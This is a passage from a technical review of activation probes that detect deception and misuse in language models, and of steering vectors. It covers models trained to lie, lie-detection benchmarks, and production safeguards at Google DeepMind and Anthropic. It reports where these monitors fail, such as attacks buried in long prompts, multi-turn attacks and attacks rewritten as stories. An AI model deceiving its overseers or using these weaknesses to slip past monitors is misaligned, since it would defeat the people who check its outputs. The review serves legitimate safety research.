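| Baseline "did you lie" probe | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with model internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

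The averages don't show how much results varied between models. On Iris, the follow-up probe had an AUROC of 0.989 for Qwen but 0.479 for Nemotron. A probe could also rank examples well but have a poorly placed threshold. The mean probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.950 on Iris but a balanced accuracy of 0.635.

EleutherAI's strong results provide little support for probes. Its text-only method asked a small trusted model to answer the question itself, list the claims in the suspect model's reply and judge whether any were false or misleading. The version with access to internals mainly added the suspect model's own assessment of the conversation. It used one linear probe, and only when the transcript included tool use and the judge found no factual claim to check. EleutherAI had trained more than ten probe variants, but many did well on development data and then fell towards chance. All five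 variants it later tested on a wider collection of datasets reversed significantly on at least one of them.

The judge succeeded partly because many of the lies in the competition were plain factual errors. EleutherAI also built a test in which the suspect model gave the same "I don't know" reply to 120 questions, half of which it could answer. Three judges still distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66–0.76, apparently because different models tend to be able to answer the same questions. This approach should work less well when the suspect model can answer many questions that the judge can't.

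Some labels were also doubtful. The competition counted a response as a lie if it contradicted the model's usual belief. EleutherAI cites an example from the benchmark that inspired this rule. The model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer, and then says that the city is in Luxembourg. Because the model announces the deception, a probe that classifies this response as honest is arguably more accurate than the label.

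### Training with one to ten positive examples

If real deception is rare, developers may have only a few confirmed cases to train on. Tyagi and Heimersheim simulated this on MASK with Llama-3.3-70B and on spam emails with Gemma 2 9B. They compared balanced training sets with sets that added many negatives, 340 for MASK and 1,750 for spam. The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best probes.

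| Task | Positives | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| MASK | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |
| Spam emails | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |

Noise is part of the problem here, because a direction estimated from a handful of positive examples has a large sampling error. Adding negative examples can't remove the error that comes from the positives. If both classes vary equally, extra negatives reduce the error of a mean difference by no more than doubling the examples in both classes would.

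The gain didn't clearly carry over to a new kind of data. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on spam text messages. With 1–10 positive examples, extra negative examples raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points. With 50–150 positive examples, both measures got slightly worse.

They also asked a language model to write more spam based on the few real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives with these synthetic emails raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Expanding the set ten- or twentyfold made performance worse. The synthetic emails were often very similar, and the probes may have begun to learn the style of the model that wrote them, so synthetic positives replace some random error with a systematic one.

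Tyagi and Heimersheim tested synthetic examples only on spam, which is much easier to imitate than a lie by a model with a hidden goal. For their MASK results, they also trained and tested on the same benchmark. The baseline of Natarajan and colleagues did poorly on part of MASK, so a few examples of the right kind of lie may be more useful than many of the wrong kind.

### Optimistic and sceptical readings

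On an optimistic reading, deception leaves a clear signal in the activations, and researchers have mostly trained probes on data that are too narrow. Probes trained on the right dataset usually do very well, and adding varied styles or instructions to answer incorrectly to the training data has fixed several failures. Cooney and colleagues found that detection of prompted lies improved with capability across 31 models, so larger models may be easier to monitor.

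In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a strategic deceiver probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth, to keep its story consistent across many situations. A probe can use those representations without needing a trusted monitor as capable as the suspect model, and a linear probe has no goals that would lead it to collude. But the team admits that generalisation to new data is an open question.

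An imperfect detector could also help during training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* examines a method that uses a lie detector to choose which responses expensive human labellers should review. Undetected deception fell from 34% in models with 1 billion parameters to 14% in models with 405 billion. However, these figures are for a detector with a recall of 99%, and most of the probes above have much lower recall on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

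Sceptics can reply that each repair removes a wrong attribute that someone has already identified. A probe trained on the test's own dataset may also reach a high AUROC through a shortcut specific to that dataset. Labels remain a problem even when researchers check them carefully. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a language model reviewed them with full information, and still found the result hard to trust.

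Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly be one of several tools for auditing a model, where even a signal that reflects general misbehaviour is useful. But they consider high-confidence claims about what a model believes "well out of reach" of current methods. The evidence better supports scepticism about this second use, mainly because detectors did much worse when models had been trained to lie and their beliefs had been verified.

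In a more decisive test, researchers would freeze the probe and its threshold before a separate team built new kinds of deception to defeat it. Cooney and colleagues recommend such contests, but in their own experiments they haven't yet trained models directly against the detectors.

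## How reliable have probes for misuse proved in deployment-like tests?

Probes for misuse can come close to the accuracy of a language model that takes much more compute to run, but a probe that works well on short prompts can miss nearly every attack in long ones. An error rate therefore applies only to a particular probe, threshold and kind of input. The most detailed evidence comes from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which both use probes in their products. Numbers below that aren't attributed to a study are calculated.

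### Google DeepMind's tests for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly all the training examples were short prompts, and only 41 were multi-turn attacks. The team left out long prompts because training on them takes a lot of compute. They also chose the thresholds on short prompts, so that the test would show how well the probes work on unfamiliar inputs.

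The test had nine parts. Four contained harmless inputs: ordinary coding requests, security questions that resemble attacks, multi-turn conversations about security, and ordinary requests surrounded by code, averaging over 900,000 tokens. The other five contained attacks: short ones, multi-turn ones, ones hidden in long code, ones wrapped in known jailbreaks, and ones that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

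The team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. A rise of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counts as much as a rise of ten percentage points in missed attacks. This ratio depends on both how bad each mistake is and how common attacks are. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, it implies that missing an attack is as bad as about 100 false alarms on ordinary requests.

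The error rates depend heavily on the choice of weights. The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. With the higher weight, the simplest linear probe missed 14% of short attacks instead of 30%, but its false alarm rate on ordinary short requests rose from 0.06% to 1.05%.

The paper's overall test errors don't seem to use the stated weights. They match the separate error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2 instead of 5. With the stated weights, the overall error would be 3.1% instead of 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the requests itself, and 4.2% instead of 2.6% for the team's preferred probe. The separate error rates are more informative than the overall error under either weighting.

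### Why long prompts break some probes

The probes differ mainly in how they combine the scores of individual tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with maxima at test time | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
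| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling-window attention (preferred) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

These classifiers all missed between 8% and 14% of short attacks, so a test on those alone would barely distinguish them. On long attacks, the share they missed ranged from none to nearly all.

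The mean linear probe fails because averaging dilutes the attack's signal. An attack that takes up 500 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contributes only 1/1,800 of the average score. Taking the maximum avoids this but gives a long harmless prompt more chances to cross the threshold. The probe that takes the maximum of a moving average also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn security conversations, compared with 8% for the mean linear probe.

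The attention probes are more flexible and can give suspicious tokens more weight. A small neural network first transforms each token's activation into a vector y. Each of several "heads" then gives the token a score v·y and a weight exp(q·y), where v and q are learned vectors, and takes the weighted average of the scores across tokens. Hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh the suspicious ones in this average. MultiMax instead takes each head's highest token score and adds these scores together.

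The preferred probe combines the two ideas by calculating the attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and using the highest average as its score. Averaging reduces the influence of a single odd token, while an attack that fills a whole window keeps its high score however long the rest of the prompt is. An ordinary attention probe worked about as well when long prompts were added to its training data, but training it then took 22 times as much compute.

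Even with the rolling-window design, the preferred probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 14% and 21% for Flash. It did better on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% to Flash's 8.7%. Average error rates understate how often a probe fails against someone who searches for its errors.

The best probe design also depends on the data. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on a different model, using public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source. The ordinary attention probe did as well as any other design on these datasets, with a median AUROC of 0.98, although it missed most long attacks in the Gemini test.

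### What 100 seeds gained, and which differences are uncertain

Unlike logistic regression, a neural-network probe can have quite different weights depending on the random seed. The team trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on the validation data. This lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the median seed, though the median gain was only 0.3 points. Changing the design made much more difference, since with median seeds the test error was 6.4% for the mean linear probe and 2.5% for the best design.

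For many designs, some other seeds did much better on the test than the chosen one. The validation data contained only short prompts, so it probably gave little information about which seeds would handle long prompts well. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might help.

The team tested which differences between designs were reliable by repeatedly resampling the seeds and picking the best each time. The preferred probe beat both linear probes every time and the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. But it beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, only 51% of the time. AlphaEvolve's search also used some long prompts as feedback, so the design's results on long prompts are a less independent test.

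The error bars for probes and language models can't be compared directly, because the probes' error bars show how much the results vary across seeds, while Flash's show the uncertainty from a limited number of test examples. Some parts of the test were small. All the published false positive rates for multi-turn conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 conversations. If so, the preferred probe wrongly flagged 7 of them (11%) and Flash wrongly flagged 12 (20%).

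### A cascade with a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined the preferred probe with Flash. The probe clears a request if its score is below one threshold, flags it if the score is above a second threshold, and sends anything in between to Flash. The probe's decision is final in the first two cases, whereas in the two-stage check described earlier, the second classifier saw everything the probe flagged.

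A cascade that used the probe and sent about 8% of requests to Flash had a lower test error than either classifier alone, according to the paper's main results, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. Another version of the cascade did better than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more requests to Flash eventually made the results worse, because the probe was right about some requests that Flash got wrong.

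The cost saving is well supported, but the accuracy gain is much less certain. Most of the error bars overlap, and the team drew the curves by varying the thresholds and looking at the test results. The error bars also rely on a rough approximation that treats the cascade's error as a weighted average of the two classifiers' errors. A weighted average can't be lower than both, so the approximation can't represent the improvement over both classifiers that the cascade is supposed to show.

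### Anthropic's production system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which targets requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe reads activations from all layers and updates its score as the model writes. Google's study used a single layer and covered only prompts.

A probe that scores an unfinished response has a labelling problem. The training label describes the whole conversation, but a conversation that ends badly can begin harmlessly. If two conversations share the same opening and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the token scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens and weight the training loss at each position t by

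wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ),

where zₜ is the averaged score at position t, τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the sum runs over all positions s. Harmless openings have low scores and therefore little weight. A high score anywhere in a harmless conversation gets a lot of weight, as it should, because one false alarm can block the rest of the response.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards. They set every classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time. The probe did better than one separate language-model classifier and almost as well as another about three times as large, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

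Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than either alone. Their scores had a lower rank correlation than the two language-model classifiers' scores did, so the probe's errors seem to be more independent. The team chose the weights for this comparison on the test set, which makes the result slightly optimistic, but equal weights did almost as well.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The team ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe sent on.

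| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious successes in red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

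In the table in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the previous generation refused 0.073% of traffic and the final system refused 0.05%, a drop of about a third. The two systems without a probe refused even less. The paper reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, but it measures that drop from 0.38%, a figure from an earlier study. The probe's clearest benefit is that it needs little computation. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computation required.

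The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that was flagged, which isn't exactly the false positive rate, though the false positive rate can't be much higher if misuse is very rare. The figure doesn't measure how many flags were correct or how much misuse the system missed.

The red-teaming results come closest to measuring recall. An attack counts as a serious success if it gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. One success in 198,000 attempts is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, a range that includes the rates for all three other systems. The protected model, the questions and the rewards also changed between some of the tests.

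The number of successful attacks found also depends on who is testing. In the bounty programme for the two-classifier system, nobody found one attack that worked on all eight questions, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### What the laboratories say about probes in service

Kramár and colleagues write that these findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but they don't report error rates from that deployment.

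Anthropic has continued to use probes in newer models. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes two-stage cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The first stage screens internal activations, and a classifier then makes the final decision on anything flagged. When the classifiers detect cybersecurity use, the system switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 calls breaking these safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

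False alarms remained a problem after release. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut switches triggered by biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false alarms from the cybersecurity safeguards than Fable 5 had at launch, but said the safeguards would still block some harmless requests because the company had chosen a wide safety margin.

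These statements show how quickly error rates can change in service, but not how many of the errors came from the probes, because the statements cover whole safeguard systems. Anyone who used the number of biology flags to track misuse would have seen a huge drop in August, even if users' behaviour hadn't changed.

### Does the same probe give the same verdict twice?

A probe's scores can change slightly even when the prompt and the probe stay the same. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on how many requests a server processes together and on the number format it uses. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured this effect with 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified the sentiment of film reviews or detected spam.

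Only 0.076% of verdicts changed between two runs when the probes read the end of the prompt, but 2.8% changed when they read the 20th generated token. Most of the increase came from changes in the generated text. If two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the response may then differ. At the 20th token, only 0.15% of verdicts changed where the generated tokens matched at all the positions Khatri checked, compared with 12.9% where at least one differed.

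Most of these changes did not show up in overall accuracy. At the 20th token, accuracy moved by an average of only 0.31 percentage points, because changes from right to wrong largely cancelled changes from wrong to right. AUROC also barely moved.

Rounding therefore adds very little random error for a fixed text, so reruns still can't serve as the repeat measurements needed to correct for attenuation. Khatri found that no verdicts changed when the models used a more precise 32-bit format and only the number of requests processed together varied. To check a flag on a generated response, an investigator should rescore the saved text, since generating the response again could produce different text.

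These figures may not apply to production monitors. Sentiment and spam are fairly easy to classify, and Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive. Even 0.076% would be more than the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged. For rare behaviours, researchers should therefore also report what share of the flags change between runs.

### Carrying a probe to a new model

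Replacing the model is a much bigger change, because the new model's activation space may have a different number of dimensions or represent the same information along different directions. Bakker and Louizos (2026) found in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that ordinary probes from one model performed at chance on another with activations of the same size.

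Their solution describes each input by its relation to a fixed set of 300 or 600 reference examples, called anchors. For each model, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector h. The description of input x consists of its angles to the anchors a:

angle = arccos( h(x)·h(a) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a)‖) ).

Every model then produces the same number of values in the same order, so a probe trained on one model's angles can run on another's. The new model has to process the anchors once, but its outputs don't need labels.

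In their safety test, Bakker and Louizos used probes to predict whether Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify content, would label a response unsafe. The table shows AUROCs on two collections of prompts. Each transferred probe was the one that had worked best across the other models for which the researchers had labels.

| Probe and model | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, same model | 0.965 | 0.886 |
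| Anchor probe, same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Anchor probe, transferred within the original six models | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| Transferred to OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Transferred to Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| Transferred to GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

Using anchors reduced performance only slightly when the model stayed the same, but transfer to another model reduced it more than one would expect from the AUROCs. Under the simple model from the first section, a fall in AUROC from 0.949 to 0.864 cuts recall at a 1% false positive rate from about 49% to 22%. Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses in recall at a 10% false positive rate than in AUROC.

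The BeaverTails results for the last three models are very uncertain because only 1.0–4.8% of their responses were unsafe, or about two to ten of the roughly 200 in the test set. The standard error for GPT-OSS was 0.126, so the probe's true performance on that model could easily be at chance or considerably better.

Probes trained on other models to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct had an AUROC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS, while probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785. The model's activations therefore contained the information, as in many of the failed transfers of deception probes, but the transferred weights didn't suit GPT-OSS.

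Probes transferred even less well when both the model and the data changed. Safety probes moved to a new model had an AUROC of 0.651 when the data also changed from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, and 0.796 when it changed from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails. The Toxic-chat conversations tended to be further from the BeaverTails anchors, which may explain the difference. Developers can measure this distance without labels, so they could use it as an early warning, but Bakker and Louizos haven't yet shown that it reliably predicts failure. Developers still need some labelled examples from the new model to find out whether a transferred probe works.

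## How much steering is lost when the direction is off?

Steering still works fairly well when the direction is slightly off. If a direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the one that works best, a push of fixed length loses 10% of its effect. At 0.66, the typical cosine for a direction built from eight stories per side, it loses a third. Pushing harder makes up the loss but increases the side effects. Steering with a good classifier's direction can lose more of the effect than sampling error does, because the best direction for detecting a concept is usually not the best one for changing it. Numbers below that aren't attributed to a study are calculated.

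### What an angle costs

Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-odds of a truthful answer. If we add a small vector δ to the activation, m changes by approximately g·δ, where g is the gradient of m with respect to the activation. The direction of g is the effective direction. A push of length a at an angle θ from it changes m by

‖g‖ × a cos θ.

The rest of the push, of length a sin θ, goes sideways and has no first-order effect on m. To restore the full effect, we must divide the push's length by cos θ, which makes the sideways part a tan θ.

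| Cosine with the effective direction | Angle | Effect kept | Sideways push | Sideways push after restoring the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 90% | 0.44a | 0.48a |
| 0.66 | 49° | 66% | 0.75a | 1.14a |
| 0.35 | 70° | 35% | 0.94a | 2.68a |

Two papers could report very different losses from equally noisy directions if they scale the steering vector differently. Suppose the true mean difference Δμ is the effective direction, and the estimate is Δμ + e, where e is sampling error and θ is the angle between the estimate and Δμ. Adding the raw estimate gives the full effect on average, because e averages to zero. But the noise makes this vector longer than Δμ by adding a perpendicular part of length ‖Δμ‖ tan θ. If researchers instead scale the vector so that it just closes the gap between the two classes' average probe scores, its length is ‖Δμ‖ cos θ and they get only cos² θ of the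 effect, which is 81% at a cosine of 0.9 and 44% at 0.66.

### When the sideways part is harmless

For small pushes, the side effect grows with the square of the push. If the model's predictions are equally sensitive in all directions, pushing hard enough to restore the full effect multiplies the side effect by 1/cos² θ. This factor is 1.2 at a cosine of 0.9, 2.3 at 0.66 and 8.2 at 0.35.

A larger side effect may still be tolerable if the sideways part is spread over thousands of unrelated directions. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proved that the probability that the cosine between a random direction and a given concept direction exceeds ε in size is at most 2exp(−(D − 1)ε²/2), where D is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance of exceeding 0.05 is at most about 1.2%, so a random sideways push barely moves any particular concept.

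But sampling error is spread less evenly than that. In the story dataset described earlier, it behaved like noise in a few dozen directions, probably related to language and genre. If there are 40 such directions, a random mix of them has a typical cosine of 0.16 with any one. For example, a deception vector built from eight stories might also make the model's writing slightly more like a diary.

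The component of the steering vector perpendicular to the effective direction is most dangerous when the error is systematic. If a deception vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the effective direction and its perpendicular component points entirely towards role-play, each unit of steering towards deception also adds 0.48 units towards role-play.

Even random directions can change behaviour substantially. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned models to forget hazardous knowledge by moving their activations on hazardous texts along a chosen direction, then tested other behaviours. With a direction meant to reduce bias, the share of stereotyped answers from Mistral-7B fell by 24.2 percentage points, but with a random direction it fell by 14.0 points. In one sentiment test, a random direction left the same model unable to answer either "positive" or "negative" for 93.2% of positive film reviews. The team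 changed the model's weights instead of adding a vector while it ran, so steering may produce effects of a different size. But researchers who don't compare against a random direction could easily attribute an effect to the concept when almost any direction would produce it.

Sadeghi and Becker compared the mean difference with a random direction when they steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Where the models had repeated the same wrong answer, the mean difference raised it by only 2–5 points. The effect of steering therefore depends on how settled the model's answer already is, as well as on the direction.

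### Why the best classifier points elsewhere

A classifier's direction tilts away from features that add noise to its score, which can make it a poor steering vector. Suppose one coordinate of the activation rises with both deception and formal language, and a second rises only with formal language. The honest and deceptive texts are equally formal on average, so the difference in class means is Δμ = (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

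A probe that reads only the first coordinate has a separation of d = 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. The Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ, points along (1, −0.8). It subtracts most of the formality from the score, which raises the separation to 3.3 and the AUROC to 0.99. But if we steer along it, the component towards deception is only 78% as long as the whole push, and there is an unwanted component against formality that is 62% as long as the push.

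We can recover the mean difference from the classifier's weights. Sadeghi and Becker use an identity from a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Haufe and colleagues. Let π be the share of positive examples. The covariance of all activations, ignoring the labels, is the within-class covariance plus the part that comes from the difference between the classes:

Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.

If we multiply this by the classifier's weights w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, the first term becomes Δμ, and the second becomes a multiple of Δμ:

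Σₕw = (1 + π(1 − π)d²)Δμ, where d² = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ.

The product Σₕw therefore points exactly along Δμ. In the example, with equal numbers of both classes, it is 3.8 times Δμ. Each entry of Σₕw is the covariance between one activation entry and the probe score. Unlike the weights, which are used to calculate the score, these covariances show how activations differ when the score is high.

This could be useful to someone who has a probe but not its training data, because estimating Σₕ takes only unlabelled activations. The inputs would need the same within-class covariance as the training data, but the share of positives could differ. The identity is exact only for the Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker note that with fewer examples than dimensions, a logistic regression probe can approach a different direction, so the conversion would then be approximate.

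The identity also doesn't prove that Δμ is the effective direction. Δμ describes how activations differ between two sets of texts, and the rest of the model may respond to only part of that difference.

### Steering along the path from classifier to mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of directions that runs from a classifier to the mean difference:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

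where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction adjusts strongly for within-class variation, like the Fisher discriminant. As λ grows, it approaches Δμ. They measured λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, so that they could compare models.

They used 14 of these directions to detect and steer truthfulness and sentiment in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive versus negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

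A direction could seem better just because it disturbed the model more, so every direction's effect was measured at the same level of side effect. The side effect was the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering, on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

Probing worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect, so choosing between the two by AUROC would have selected the weaker steering vector.

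The team repeated the test at ten layers in each model, using six directions. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered about as well as the best one were closer to the mean difference than the directions that probed about as well as the best one. The two ranges overlapped in four of these cases. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference barely steered. The 60 combinations share three models and two datasets, so they are far from independent.

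It is less clear whether an intermediate direction steers better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best intermediate direction had a 27–56% larger effect on new reviews. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

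For truthfulness, no intermediate direction was clearly better than the mean difference at the main layer. At a later layer of Qwen, one intermediate direction was 2.4 times as effective, but mostly because the mean difference had lost about four fifths of its effect there. In Gemma, removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, which made an intermediate direction look 87% better. A researcher who reports such a ratio should also report how well the mean difference steered.

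### Where the cosine prediction fails

If only the part of a push along Δμ matters, we can predict each direction's effect relative to the mean difference without steering with it:

relative effect ≈ relative strength allowed × cosine with Δμ.

The allowed strength is the strongest push that stays within the side-effect limit. Directions near the best probes had a cosine of only 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference, Δμ. Their allowed strength was 1.3–1.5 times that of Δμ, which offset a small part of the lost steering.

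| Concept and model | λ = τ, predicted | λ = τ, measured | λ = 100τ, predicted | λ = 100τ, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.59 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.16 |

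The prediction matches the shape of the curves well, with correlations of 0.91–1.00 across the 14 directions, but individual values can be off by almost a factor of two. For truthfulness in Llama, the direction near the best probe did worse than predicted, so the sideways part may have weakened the steering. For sentiment, it seems to have helped.

In Gemma, the prediction was too low throughout. According to Sadeghi and Becker, Gemma's mean difference, Δμ, contains a large component that neither separates the classes nor steers the model. This component lengthens Δμ and lowers its cosine with every useful direction, so the cosine makes the loss of steering look larger than it is.

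In an extreme example, Sadeghi and Becker translated Qwen's mean difference for the "unknown" direction into Gemma's activation space with a linear map they had fitted on unrelated text. Steering Gemma with the translated direction raised abstention on inconsistent wrong answers by 7 points, compared with 18 for Gemma's own direction and 1 for a random one. It did so even though its cosine with Gemma's own direction was −0.36, from which the simple prediction is a drop in abstention.

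A low cosine with the mean difference is therefore a reason to test a direction rather than reject it. How well the direction steers depends on its angle with g, and researchers can measure the effect of that angle directly by steering held-out prompts while holding the side effect fixed.

### Does a good probe predict good steering?

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared several methods, including trained probes and the mean difference. According to Sadeghi and Becker's summary, these two could detect concepts equally well but had different effects when used to intervene. The mean difference was also a strong baseline for steering.

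Classification accuracy is an even worse guide to where in the model to steer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained logistic regression probes that were more than 93% accurate at every layer of a small Gemma model, yet mean-difference steering at the early layers had no effect on the answers. In terms of the formula above, ‖g‖ cos θ was close to zero at those layers, and a probe's accuracy provides no information about either factor.

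Billa proposes a different predictor, the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activation from a middle layer and checks whether the correct next word gets the highest score. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts in each of five models, the highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 with the largest steering effect.

That correlation partly reflects concepts for which both numbers were near zero. Among concepts with a logit-lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two small models but stayed at 0.84–0.93 in three others. Some individual predictions also failed. One gender concept had an accuracy of 0.50 but could hardly be steered, because the target word "she" already had a probability of about 0.4. For geography, steering at the recommended layer had only 0.1% of the effect of steering at the best layer.

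The predictor and the outcome are also closely related by design, since both depend on how the output step treats one particular word. Billa tested mainly single-word answers, such as a country's continent. No single word corresponds to deception, so a developer couldn't apply the method to it directly. Still, the result shows that researchers need to check whether later layers use the direction.

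A probe's weights can still be useful for steering. When Dang and colleagues added the weights of a logistic regression probe for truthfulness to a model's activations, the model's results on truthfulness questions improved as they increased the strength. We would expect this from a direction with a modest but positive cosine.

Steering also seems to lose more than detection when a direction is translated from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker translated directions between every pair of their three models. Probes kept 81–91% of their AUROC above chance, while mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of the gap comes from AUROC being close to its maximum. When measured by separation instead, the probes kept only 65–79%, but this was still a larger share than the mean differences kept in 9 of the 12 comparisons.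 The maps used for translation also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than unrelated text, so some of the steering loss may come from the maps.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Even when steering works on average, it can push many individual inputs the wrong way. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested mean-difference steering on 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using seven types of training prompt. Steering made the desired answer less likely relative to the alternative for 29–43% of inputs, depending on the prompt type. Across datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

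These figures count every change in the wrong direction, however small. But if the effects were normally distributed, the figures would imply an average effect only 0.18–0.55 standard deviations above zero, so the variation between inputs would be large relative to the average effect.

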